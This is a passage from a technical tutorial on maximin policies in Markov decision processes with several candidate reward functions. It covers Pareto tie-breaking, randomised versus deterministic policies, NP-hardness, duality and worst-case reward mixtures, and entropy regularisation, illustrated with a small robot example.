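One policy Pareto dominates another if its return is at least as high under every candidate and higher under at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no policy has a higher return under every candidate. Every maximin policy is weakly Pareto optimal, since a policy with a higher return under every candidate would also have a higher minimum. But a maximin policy need not be Pareto optimal. For example, the policy with b = 1/3 is weakly Pareto optimal because no policy has a higher return under C, but leaving at once dominates it.

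Grand-Clément proves both facts, and also that at least one maximin policy is Pareto optimal whenever the set of attainable returns is closed and bounded, as it is here. However, a Pareto optimal policy need not be maximin, and its guarantee may be very poor. With the original candidates A and B, for example, always staying is Pareto optimal because no other policy earns as much under A, but it guarantees 0.

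Researchers in robust optimisation, which optimises the worst case over a set of scenarios, have studied this problem. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, say that robust optimisation problems usually have several worst-case optimal solutions, which may perform very differently in the other scenarios. They credit Iancu and Trichakis with raising the issue in 2014, in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*. Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues (2021) give the example, in *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces*, of a logistics company that can open five hubs. Any five hubs earn 25 in the worst case. If the five include a particular pair, they earn up to 30 in better cases, so a company that looked only at the worst case could miss the extra income.

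### The tie-breaking program

A second linear program fixes this. It keeps the flow constraints and μ ≥ 0, requires every candidate's return to be at least t*, and maximises the sum of the K returns. Here t* is the maximin value from the first program. The resulting policy is maximin because its return is at least t* under every candidate. It is also Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would satisfy the same constraints and have a larger sum, which contradicts the maximisation. With candidates B and C, the sum is 3b + 1, which is largest at b = 1, so the robot leaves at once.

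Maximising the sum of the returns without fixing t* can lower the guarantee. With all three candidates A, B and C, the guarantee is the smallest of 2 − 2b, 3b and 1, which reaches its maximum, t* = 1, for every b from 1/3 to 1/2. The sum of the returns is 3 + b, so maximising it without fixing t* would give b = 1, where the robot earns nothing under A. Fixing t* gives b = 1/2, with returns of 1, 3/2 and 1.

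Any weighted sum with all weights positive can replace the plain sum, as a general result by Adelhütte and colleagues implies for a finite list. A weight of zero can fail. For example, with candidates B and C, putting all the weight on C makes every solution tie again. The choice of weights can also change the answer. In the case with three candidates, giving A twice the weight of the others changes the sum to 5 − b and the answer to b = 1/3. Every b from 1/3 to 1/2 is Pareto optimal there, because raising the return under B lowers the return under A by the same amount. The weights therefore express a preference between candidates that the maximin objective leaves open.

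Designers who already have a maximin policy may not want to lose reward under any candidate. The tie-breaking program can cause such a loss. For example, a policy with b = 1/3 earns 4/3 under A, but equal weights would move it to b = 1/2, where it earns 1. Adelhütte and colleagues avoid this with a variant that requires the new policy to do at least as well as the old one under every candidate, instead of only reaching t*, and then maximises the same kind of weighted sum. If the sum can't increase, the old policy was already Pareto optimal; otherwise, the new policy dominates it and is Pareto optimal.

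A single program can also do all of this. Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, divide resources among agents that each have their own reward function. They maximise t plus ε/K times the sum of the returns, where ε is a small positive number. They prove that the result is Pareto optimal by the same argument as before, since a dominating policy would have a larger sum and no lower a minimum. The difficulty is choosing ε. For the robot with candidates A and B, the objective is the smaller of 2 − 2b and 3b, plus (ε/2)(2 + b). Beyond b = 2/5 its slope is −2 + ε/2, so the solution stays at b = 2/5 as long as ε is less than 4. Above 4, the robot leaves at once and its guaranteed return is 0. Zhang and Shah suggest larger values of ε for designers who want to trade some fairness for a higher total.

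The threshold for ε is rarely this easy to find, and an ε small enough to be safe may be too small for the solver to distinguish from rounding error. Solving two programs avoids having to choose ε but requires a second run. Rounding can cause problems there too, because if the computed t* is slightly too high, the tie-breaking program has no feasible policy. Lowering t* by a tiny amount before the second run fixes this.

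## Why does the best guarantee usually need a randomised policy?

The robot guarantees 6/5 if it leaves Home with probability 1/4 at every step, while its two deterministic policies guarantee nothing. Randomising is never necessary when there is only one reward function. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that with several, it can produce combinations of returns that no deterministic policy attains.

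### The shape of the attainable returns

Each policy can be plotted as a point whose K coordinates are its returns under the K candidates. The occupancy polytope is the convex hull of its corners, which correspond to deterministic policies. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so the attainable points are the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points. Grand-Clément proves this for any finite list of reward functions with shared transition probabilities. For the robot, the attainable set is the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 3).

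The points whose coordinates are both at least t fill a quadrant with its tip at (t, t). As t rises, the quadrant slides up the diagonal, and the maximin value is the last t at which it still touches the attainable set. For the robot this happens at t = 6/5, where the tip touches the segment between its ends. Points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line instead, and as the average rises, the line last touches the polygon at a corner or along a whole edge, including its two corners. Since deterministic policies attain the corners, one of them always maximises the weighted average, but maximising the minimum often requires a randomised policy.

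Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, consider a commuter who can cycle or take a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants both a high chance of arriving within 40 minutes and a short average journey. No deterministic plan gives both more than a 90% chance of arriving on time and an average below 27 minutes. A random choice between always waiting for the train and trying the train twice before cycling achieves both. Main and Randour conclude that in many problems with several objectives, randomisation is useful only for balancing the objectives.

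Randomised policies can also beat deterministic ones on measures other than the minimum. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) show this in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for a weighted sum that gives the largest weight to the lowest return, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on. For the robot, the policy that guarantees 6/5 is also the best on this measure whenever the lower return has more than 3/5 of the weight. When it has less, leaving at once is best.

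### When is a deterministic policy enough?

A deterministic policy is maximin if it is optimal for some candidate k and earns at least as much under every other candidate as it does under k. Any other policy earns no more under k, so its guarantee can't be higher. Both deterministic solutions in the variants of the robot problem meet this condition. If candidate A also gives a reward of 4 at Site, leaving at once is optimal for B and earns more under A. If the robot is equally likely to start at Home or at Site, always staying is optimal for A and earns more under B.

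A deterministic policy also suffices when the reward for each state and action can vary independently of all the others. Visit counts are never negative, so the worst reward function then has the lowest possible reward everywhere. Only that function matters, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. If the reward for staying could be 0 or 1 and the reward at Site could independently be 0 or 3, the worst case would be 0 everywhere and no policy could guarantee more than 0. But under the original candidates, a reward function that gives 0 at Home gives 3 at Site, and the robot exploits this link by flipping a coin.

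In the remaining cases, a deterministic policy is maximin only if two or more reward functions tie for its lowest return. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so such a tie would be a coincidence.

### How much randomness is needed?

Very little, as it turns out. The counting argument that made the corners of the occupancy polytope deterministic also works for the whole linear program, in the form with a slack δ_k for each candidate. Suppose that the policy visits V states and that B of the K candidates are binding. Then V + K equations remain, so a corner has at most V + K nonzero unknowns. The unknown t, which may have either sign, always takes up one place, and the slacks of the candidates that are not binding take up K − B. That leaves room for at most

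V + K − 1 − (K − B) = V + B − 1

positive visit counts. Every visited state needs at least one, so the policy uses at most B − 1 actions beyond one per visited state. A maximin policy for 10,000 states and three candidates therefore needs a coin in at most two states.

The robot visits two states and has two binding candidates, so the bound allows three positive visit counts, and the robot uses all three.

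The bound applies only to corners, and a problem with ties also has optimal solutions that are not corners. With candidates B and C, where C gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, every b from 1/3 to 1 is optimal. At b = 1 only C is binding, so the bound allows no extra action, and the robot leaves at once. At b = 1/2 only C is binding too, but the robot leaves with probability 1/3 at each step. This solution lies between two corners, so the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, would never return it, but an interior-point solver might.

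### The same bound for constrained MDPs

The bound was proved for constrained MDPs before it was used for maximin problems. In a constrained MDP, the goal is to maximise return under one reward function while meeting minimum returns under others. According to *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008), Feinberg and Shwartz proved in 1996 that a feasible problem with K constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, such a policy randomises between two actions in at most one state (*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, 2011).

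Once we know the maximin value t*, we can find a maximin policy by maximising the return under candidate 1 while requiring a return of at least t* under each of the other K − 1 candidates. Any maximin policy meets these constraints and earns at least t* under candidate 1, so the best policy for the constrained problem earns at least t* under every candidate and is also maximin. The problem has K − 1 constraints, so the 1996 theorem gives at most K − 1 extra actions, which agrees with the count above.

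*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same counting argument to a different objective, the average reward in the worst outcomes. Its linear program has at most two more independent constraints than there are states, and one variable other than the visit frequencies must be positive, so the policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

The corners of the linear program's feasible region are also useful when the agent has to learn the environment. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, note that changing the randomisation probabilities slightly makes the policy only slightly worse, so there is a clear gap between the best corner and the other corners but not between the best policy and all other policies. By considering only corners, they reduce the number of samples needed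 for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε² to roughly 1/ε.

### Tossing the coin once or at every step

The robot could toss its coin before the start instead of at every step. An up-front mixture draws one deterministic policy at random and follows it throughout. Suppose that the robot decides to leave at once with probability 0.4 and to stay forever with probability 0.6. Its expected visit counts, in the order stay, leave, Site, are

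0.6 × (2, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1, 1) = (6/5, 2/5, 2/5).

The linear program gave the same visit counts for the robot that leaves with probability 1/4 at each step. The two robots have the same occupancy measure, so they have the same expected return under every reward function.

Leaving with probability 1/4 at each step corresponds to leaving with probability 0.4 in a single up-front toss. The per-step probability is smaller because the robot gets a new chance to leave at each toss. If it tossed the 1/4 coin once and kept to the result, it would earn 3/2 under A but only 3/4 under B. Denardo and colleagues give a formula for converting per-step probabilities to up-front ones. The up-front probability of an action is the number of times the randomised policy takes it, divided by the number of visits the state would receive if the agent always took that action there. This gives (6/5)/2 = 0.6 for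 staying and (2/5)/1 = 0.4 for leaving.

The conversion is simpler when every run has a fixed number of steps. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes drawing all the random actions in advance, one for each combination of state and step. The resulting table of actions is a deterministic policy. No combination occurs twice in a run, so following a table drawn this way gives the same distribution over runs as drawing each action when it is needed.

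The up-front mixture never needs more than K policies. Denardo and colleagues show that a randomised policy with m extra actions has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic stationary policies, and a corner solution has at most K − 1 extra actions. They also show that the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. Designers with three candidate reward functions would have to review one policy and at most two small modifications of it.

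Main and Randour get a slightly larger number, K + 1, because their result covers every attainable combination of returns, including those in the interior of the set. A maximin point can't be in the interior, since one could then raise all the returns at once.

### What differs in practice

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) notes that the actions of an up-front mixture are not independent of each other given the states. Seeing the mixed robot stay once is enough to know that it will stay forever, but seeing the step-by-step robot stay doesn't help predict its next move.

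The spread of returns also differs. The table compares the two robots with a third, which has a clock and decides before it starts whether to stay once or twice before leaving. Its average leave entry is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 2/5, so all three robots have an expected return of 6/5 under both candidates.

| Way of randomising | Standard deviation under A | Standard deviation under B | Lowest possible return |
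|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start: leave at once (0.4) or never (0.6) | 0.98 | 1.47 | 0 |
| At every step: leave with probability 1/4 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Before the start: stay once (0.6) or twice (0.4), then leave | 0.24 | 0.37 | 3/4 |

A designer who will run the robot only once would presumably prefer the last, which never earns less than 3/4 whatever the draw and whichever candidate is right. In general, randomising tends to increase the spread. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that some deterministic policy always attains the smallest possible variance, while the largest generally requires a randomised one. (The robot that always stays has no variance at all, but it also has no guarantee.)

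With many robots, the designer does not need to randomise. If a fixed assignment makes sixty of a hundred robots stay and the other forty leave, the average return per robot is exactly 6/5 under either candidate reward function.

The up-front mixture is easier to explain and debug because each run has only one random choice. Once an engineer knows which policy was drawn, the robot's actions follow a fixed rule. To replay a robot that randomises at every step, the engineer needs a record of every random choice.

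Randomising at each step protects the robot better against leaks than drawing a whole policy up front. If the drawn policy leaks before the opponent chooses a reward function, the opponent can pick the candidate under which that policy earns nothing. A robot that randomises as it goes has nothing to leak at the start, because it hasn't made its random choices yet.

An outsider cannot tell from a single run whether the operator drew the policy fairly. A robot that leaves at once may have drawn that policy with probability 0.4, or its operator may always make it leave. Over a hundred runs, an inspector should see about 40 departures, give or take 10. For a single important run, the operator could hold the draw in public, or publish a cryptographic commitment to a random number beforehand and reveal the number afterwards. A fair draw is useful only if the agent then follows the chosen policy.

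### Finding the best deterministic policy is hard

Finding the deterministic policy with the highest guarantee is NP-hard, even with two candidate reward functions. A fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of problems for which nobody has found one, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist. For example, solving the linear program and taking the most likely action in each state fails for the robot. Its best randomised policy stays with probability 3/4, so rounding makes it stay forever and gives a guarantee of 0.

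The proof uses Partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether one can divide a list of positive whole numbers a_1, …, a_n into two groups with equal sums. The proof turns the list into an MDP as follows.

1. The agent starts in one of n states, each with probability 1/n.
2. In state i it has two actions. One pays a_i under candidate A and nothing under B, and the other pays a_i under B and nothing under A.
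3. After that the run ends.

A deterministic policy assigns each number to A or to B. Its two returns are the sums of the two groups divided by n, and they add up to T/n, where T is the sum of all the numbers. The guarantee is therefore at most T/(2n), and it reaches this value exactly when the two groups have equal sums. An algorithm that finds the best deterministic policy would therefore also solve Partition.

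If the policy can randomise, the problem is trivial, because tossing a fair coin in every state gives T/(2n) under both candidates. For the numbers 5, 4 and 3, the best division is 5 against 4 + 3, so the best deterministic policy guarantees 5/3, while the maximin value is 6/3 = 2. A corner solution needs to randomise in only one state. For example, the agent can give 5 to A and 4 to B, then give 3 to A with probability 1/3 and to B otherwise, so that each candidate receives 6 on average.

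In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) prove the closely related result that deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can reach two given targets is NP-complete. Their proof puts the numbers into the probabilities of the first step instead of the rewards. Checking whether a given policy reaches both targets is quick, but finding one that does is hard, since the models in their experiments often have more than 10^10,000 deterministic stationary policies.

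Randomising makes the problem easy only because the candidates share their transition probabilities. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also reduces from Partition, but uses two candidate transition models instead of two reward functions. Finding the best policy that depends only on the current state and time is then NP-hard, whether or not the policy may randomise.

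Partition is hard only when the numbers are large, since a simple table-filling method solves it quickly for small ones. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) proves a stronger result for a different set of candidates. Each final state has a normal reward and a lower one, and a budget limits how many final states can give the lower reward in any one candidate. With only two stages and a budget of one, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even when the numbers are small.

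In one construction, chance sends the agent to one of 3n states, where it chooses one of n final states. Each final state normally pays 1, but in the worst case the one the policy reaches most often pays 0. The policy's guarantee is therefore 1 minus the probability of reaching that state. The best possible guarantee is 1 − 1/n, which requires reaching all n final states equally often. A deterministic policy can do this only if the probabilities of the 3n states can be divided into n groups with equal sums. A randomised policy can always do it by choosing among the final states with equal probability.

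Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke also show that the randomised guarantee can be larger than the deterministic one by an arbitrarily large factor. For two stages and a budget of one, they give a fast algorithm that achieves nearly a fifth of the best deterministic value. For more stages and larger budgets, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that value unless P = NP.

These results concern the hardest cases, which designers may not face. Delgrange and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to approximate the best deterministic trade-offs for models with tens of thousands of states. The same idea works for maximin. The designer adds an unknown x(s, a) that must be 0 or 1, and requires that the x(s, a) in each state add up to 1 and that μ(s, a) ≤ x(s, a)/(1 − γ). The policy can then use only one action per state. For constrained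 problems, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) proves that near-optimal deterministic policies are computable in polynomial time.

### Can a random choice be justified?

Some designers will want a deterministic policy however much it weakens the guarantee. In Grand-Clément's health care example, the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A randomised policy would choose treatments partly at random, which is hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out. Delgrange and colleagues give the example of product design, where all copies of a product should be the same. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* describes a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

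Some of these worries are about tossing the coin at every step. A car that picks one complete driving policy before the trip doesn't swerve unpredictably between lanes. With two candidates, the counting bound also limits the random choice to at most one state, which experts can examine in advance. Neither action there is simply better than the other. For the robot, staying and leaving have equal value under the worst-case mixture, which gives A 3/5 of the weight and B 2/5.

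Medicine accepts random assignment in clinical trials when doctors don't know which treatment is better, because the trial helps them find out. The agent here learns nothing from randomising, so a patient could reasonably ask why the hospital didn't just choose a treatment. The hospital would have to answer that it wants protection against the worst candidate reward function on average over the draw, or over many patients. This is a weak answer for a single patient if no opponent is involved, because for any fixed probabilities of the candidates, some deterministic policy has an expected return at least as high as the mixture's.

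Delgrange and colleagues point out that memory and randomness are partly interchangeable, although without randomisation the best policy may need an arbitrarily large memory. For example, the robot that stays once and then leaves uses memory instead of randomness and guarantees 1, which is five sixths of the maximin value.

Designers who insist on a deterministic policy can bound how much of the guarantee they lose. The linear program's value is an upper bound on the guarantee of every deterministic policy, so they can compare it with the guarantee of any deterministic policy they have found, even if they don't know whether a better one exists. With the numbers 5, 4 and 3, the deterministic policy guarantees 5/3 and the linear program's value is 2, a loss of one sixth.

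## What does the worst-case mixture of reward functions tell us?

Evaluating the robot's policy under each candidate shows that it guarantees 6/5, but not that no other policy guarantees more. Every linear program has a dual, which can be used to prove this. For the maximin problem, solving the dual also gives a weight for each candidate reward function. Designers can use these weights to see which candidates limit the guarantee, and by how much.

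### Proving that a maximum is a maximum

Take the small linear program from the introduction, which maximises x_1 + 2x_2 subject to x_1 ≤ 3, −x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 7, −2x_1 + x_2 ≤ 2 and nonnegativity. Its maximum is 13, and there is a proof that doesn't involve checking corners. Double the first constraint and add the second:

x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 2 × 3 + 7 = 13.

The multipliers here are 2, 1 and 0. Other nonnegative multipliers also give upper bounds if the combined left side is at least x_1 + 2x_2. The dual program is the problem of choosing the multipliers that give the lowest bound. By the duality theorem of linear programming, this bound equals the maximum whenever the original program has an optimal solution.

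The same recipe works for the maximin program. Give each constraint t ≤ R_k a multiplier q_k ≥ 0, and let the q_k add up to 1. Adding the multiplied constraints gives

t ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_q(s, a), where r_q = Σ_k q_k r_k.

The function r_q is the mixed reward, a weighted average of the candidates. Now choose a number v(s) for every state, large enough that v(s) ≥ r_q(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) v(s′) for every action. Then

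Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_q(s, a) ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) [v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) v(s′)] = Σ_s p_0(s) v(s).

The last step uses the flow constraints. Each v(s) is multiplied by the visits leaving s minus the discounted visits arriving, which is p_0(s). The dual program is therefore to minimise Σ_s p_0(s) v(s) over q and v, subject to

- v(s) ≥ Σ_k q_k r_k(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) v(s′) for every state s and action a,
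- Σ_k q_k = 1, and q_k ≥ 0 for every candidate k.

The inequalities on v are the Bellman inequalities. For fixed weights q, the smallest v that satisfies them gives the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from each state under r_q. The dual program thus finds the worst-case mixture, which is the set of weights that makes the best policy's expected discounted reward as low as possible.

For the robot, the inequalities are v(Home) ≥ q_A + ½ v(Home) for staying, v(Home) ≥ ½ v(Site) for leaving, and v(Site) ≥ 3q_B + ½ v(Site). The smallest solution has v(Site) = 6q_B and v(Home) = max(2q_A, 3q_B).

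| Weight on A | Weight on B | Best return under the mixed reward | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Leave at once |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | Leave at once |
| 3/5 | 2/5 | 6/5 | Any |
| 4/5 | 1/5 | 8/5 | Always stay |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Always stay |

The lowest entry is 6/5, so no policy can guarantee more than that, which completes the proof. The other rows give valid but weaker bounds. Park and colleagues prove that the best return is always a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights, as it is in the table. This is because each deterministic policy's return is linear in the weights, and the best return is the highest of these finitely many linear functions.

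### A game with two players

As in McMahan and colleagues' sensor problem, the two programs can naturally be read as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a policy to maximize the return and an opponent chooses the reward function to minimize it.

If neither player may randomise, the order of play matters. A robot that commits first can guarantee only 0, but one that already knows the opponent's choice always earns at least 2. Randomising closes this gap. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (2021) summarises von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 as the fact that a player can hold its cost to a certain threshold with a fixed strategy, whatever the opponents do. In the notation used here,

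max over π of min over q of R_q(π) = min over q of max over π of R_q(π),

where R_q(π) is the return of π under r_q. On the left, letting the opponent mix makes no difference, because an average of returns is never below the lowest of them. The left side is therefore the maximin value, and the right side is the dual program.

The usual proof requires a payoff that is concave in the first player's choice. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* that returns are not concave in a policy's probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Grand-Clément proves the equality using visit counts instead of policy probabilities. The payoff is then a sum of products of visit counts and rewards, which is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.

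A saddle point is a policy π\* and a mixture q\* such that neither player gains by changing only their own choice. For the robot, π\* leaves with probability 1/4 at each step, and q\* has weights 3/5 and 2/5. If either is held fixed, the return is 6/5 whatever the other is. The policy in a saddle point is always a maximin policy. The opponent can't lower its return by changing q\*, so the policy guarantees the return it earns under q\*. Any other policy earns at most that much under q\*, so it can't guarantee more.

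McMahan and colleagues observe that the opponent can draw a new reward function from q at every step, instead of drawing one and keeping it, with the same effect in expectation. In their example, a security guard has several cameras but only one monitor. The guard should switch between cameras at random, showing each one for a share of the time equal to its weight in q.

### Which candidates and actions matter

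At an optimal solution, every inequality in the chain that led to the dual must hold with equality. This gives two rules, known as complementary slackness.

1. Only binding candidates get weight. The first inequality is an equality only if Σ_k q_k (R_k − t) = 0. No term can be negative, so each is zero, and a candidate whose return exceeds t has q_k = 0.
2. A maximin policy uses only actions that are optimal for the mixed reward. In the second inequality, any action with μ(s, a) > 0 must satisfy its Bellman inequality with equality.

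Suppose we add a candidate D that gives a reward of 1 at every step, wherever the robot is. Its return is 2 under every policy, well above 6/5, so an opponent trying to minimize the robot's return gives D a weight of 0.

In the laser-tag problem of McMahan and colleagues, which has 32 possible sensor placements, the worst-case mixture gives four placements weights of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11. The other 28 share the remaining weight of about 0.01. A planner could tell from these weights which sensor positions force the robot to vary its route.

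Park and colleagues trained a traffic-light controller with one reward function for each of four roads, based on the negative of the waiting time there. Four times as many cars came from the north and south as from the east and west. Their method learned average weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. With their method, the worst-served road had a return of −1455, compared with −2397 for a standard method trained on the plain average of the rewards. The learned weights are approximate, but they indicate which roads are hardest to serve.

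Neither rule works in reverse. A binding candidate may have zero weight, and the maximin policy may avoid some actions that are optimal for the mixed reward. Deleting the candidates with zero weight is also unsafe, because they may rule out bad policies. Suppose the candidates are A, B and the earlier C, which gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and so has a return of 1 under every policy. The maximin value is 1, and all the weight is on C. Deleting A and B leaves the value at 1, but every policy now attains it, including always staying, which has a return of 0 under B.

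### The weights as prices

Suppose that the robot receives a bonus of ε under candidate A, whatever it does. The two returns are now 2 − 2b + ε and 3b, where b is the leave entry of the occupancy measure. They are equal at b = (2 + ε)/5, and the guarantee is

3b = 6/5 + 0.6ε.

A has weight 0.6 in the worst-case mixture, so adding a small bonus ε to every policy's return under A would raise the guaranteed return by 0.6ε. The same bonus under B would raise it by 0.4ε, and under D it would add nothing. Economists call these weights shadow prices.

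A shadow price is valid only for limited changes. Once the bonus under A reaches 3, the robot leaves at once and guarantees a return of 3, and a larger bonus doesn't raise that guarantee. An increase can never raise the guaranteed return by more than the shadow price indicates, because the opponent could keep the old mixture and will change it only to lower the robot's return.

The same reasoning shows how changing a single entry in the reward tables affects the guarantee. A small increase in r_k(s, a) raises the return under candidate k by μ(s, a) times the increase, and so raises the guarantee by q_k μ(s, a) times the increase. The factor q_k μ(s, a) is 0.6 × 6/5 = 0.72 for the reward for staying under A, and 0.4 × 2/5 = 0.16 for the reward at Site under B. Designers who can check only one of these two rewards should probably check the first, since a small error there changes the guarantee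 4.5 times as much as an equal error in the second.

The weights, like the maximin policy, depend on the scale of each reward function. If every reward under A were ten times as large, the weight on A would fall from 3/5 to 3/23. A low weight is therefore not evidence that a candidate is unimportant or unlikely.

### The weights as beliefs

With rewards in place of losses, the worst-case mixture is what statisticians call a least favourable prior. Statisticians choose a rule for estimating an unknown quantity, and want its expected loss, or risk, to be low whatever the true value is. A Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible value, called a prior, and minimises the average risk under it. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* define the least favourable prior as the one for which the lowest achievable average risk is highest.

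*Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) derives that the best average risk under any prior is at most the minimax risk. Similarly, the best expected return under any weights on the reward functions is at least the maximin value. Designers can therefore pick any weights, solve one ordinary MDP, and get an upper bound on every policy's worst-case return. For the robot, equal weights give an upper bound of 3/2.

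By the second slackness rule, a maximin policy is also optimal for an agent that maximises expected reward and believes that A is right with probability 3/5. This makes the maximin agent look less eccentric, since it acts like an ordinary agent with particular beliefs. But this is a weak endorsement, because Grand-Clément proves that, with shared transition probabilities, every weakly Pareto optimal policy is optimal for some weights. For example, always staying is optimal with all the weight on A.

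The weights also don't behave like beliefs. If the robot is equally likely to start at Home or at Site, the worst-case mixture puts all its weight on A instead of 3/5. The starting place is not evidence about which reward function is right, so it wouldn't change a reasonable person's probabilities. Similarly, in Hoff's example of estimating a coin's chance of heads from n tosses with squared-error loss, a least favourable prior is Beta(√n/2, √n/2). This prior depends on the number of tosses planned, which shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of the coin. It is Beta(5, 5) for 100 tosses and Beta(50, 50) for 10,000, which is far more concentrated around a fair coin.

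### Why optimising the mixed reward can fail

Solving the dual, forming the mixed reward, and running a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs on it can produce a policy with the worst possible guarantee. McMahan and colleagues warned in 2003 that a deterministic best response to the opponent's mixture is not in general part of an equilibrium.

Park and colleagues show this with a one-state example, where the three actions have rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The worst-case mixture gives each reward function a weight of 1/2, so the mixed rewards are 3/2, 3/2 and 1. A standard algorithm always picks the first action or always picks the second, which earns nothing under one of the two reward functions. The maximin policy chooses these two actions with equal probability and guarantees a return of 3 when γ = 1/2. Even always choosing the third action, which has the lowest mixed reward, guarantees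 more than the standard algorithm's policy.

The first two actions have the same mixed reward, so maximizing it gives no reason to balance them. Balance matters only because the opponent could respond to an unbalanced policy, which it can't do when the mixture is fixed. Better estimates of the weights don't help either, because the robot leaves at once or stays forever unless its weight on A is exactly 3/5.

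The statistics notes have a similar case with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. A player sees a ball drawn from one of them and guesses which urn it came from. The loss from a wrong guess is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2. The least favourable prior gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11. Under this prior, the player should guess urn 2 on red and urn 1 on green, but both guesses are equally good on blue. The worst-case expected loss is 3 if the player always guesses urn 2 on blue, and 3.6 if the player always guesses urn 1. Guessing urn 1 on blue with probability 9/22 lowers the expected loss to 24/11, or about 2.2, whichever urn the ball came from.

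The safe procedure is to take the policy from the visit counts μ, which most linear programming solvers return along with the dual weights. By the saddle-point argument, a policy from another source is maximin if it is optimal for the mixed reward and its return under every candidate with positive weight equals its lowest return across all candidates.

If only one policy is optimal for the worst-case mixture, ignoring choices in states it never visits, then that policy is maximin, because some maximin policy must be optimal for the mixture. But an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the optimal policy can be unique only when a deterministic policy is maximin.

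### Adding a reward for randomness

Park and colleagues address this by adding α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities to every candidate reward at each step. Entropy is −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 for a deterministic choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. With this bonus, the best policy for any fixed weights is unique, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, bonuses included. Solving the regularised dual therefore gives the policy as well as the weights.

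In the one-state example, the policy chooses each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))) and the third with the remaining probability. It therefore differs slightly from the maximin policy for every α above 0 and approaches it as α shrinks. The table shows the guarantee, excluding the bonus, first with the correct weights and then with weights that are off by 0.01.

| α | Probability of third action | Guarantee, weights 0.50 and 0.50 | Guarantee, weights 0.51 and 0.49 |
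|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.77 | 2.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | Almost 0 | 3.00 | 0.01 |

A small α removes the bias but makes the policy extremely sensitive to errors in the weights. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the same limit for entropy-regularised games. As long as the entropy term is present, the solution is unique and stable, so an algorithm can follow it while gradually reducing the term, but the original problem's difficulties return in the limit. Anyone who uses the bonus should also report the guarantee without it.

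With m actions, the bonus is worth at most α log m/(1 − γ) in total, so a correct solution to the regularised problem has a guarantee at most that far below the maximin value. But the policy also gives every action some probability in every state, including actions that are bad under all the candidates.

Byeon and colleagues add a second entropy term, which spreads the opponent's weights over several candidates and makes learning more stable, but the weights are then no longer the worst-case mixture. Their convergence theorem requires this term's coefficient to be above a threshold. For the robot, that threshold is above 3,000 whatever the coefficient on the policy's entropy, and a coefficient that large keeps the weights within a thousandth of equal. Apart from the effect of the policy's entropy bonus, the solution is practically that of the plain average, which the maximin objective was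 meant to avoid. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so learning may also converge with smaller coefficients.

### When there are several worst-case mixtures

Add to A and B a candidate E that pays 3/5 at every step. Its return is 6/5 under every policy, which equals the maximin value. The mixture with weights 3/5 on A and 2/5 on B still gives a best return of 6/5, but so do the mixture with all its weight on E and any weighted average of the two. The maximin policy is unchanged and still unique, but a solver may report any weight on A from 0 to 3/5.

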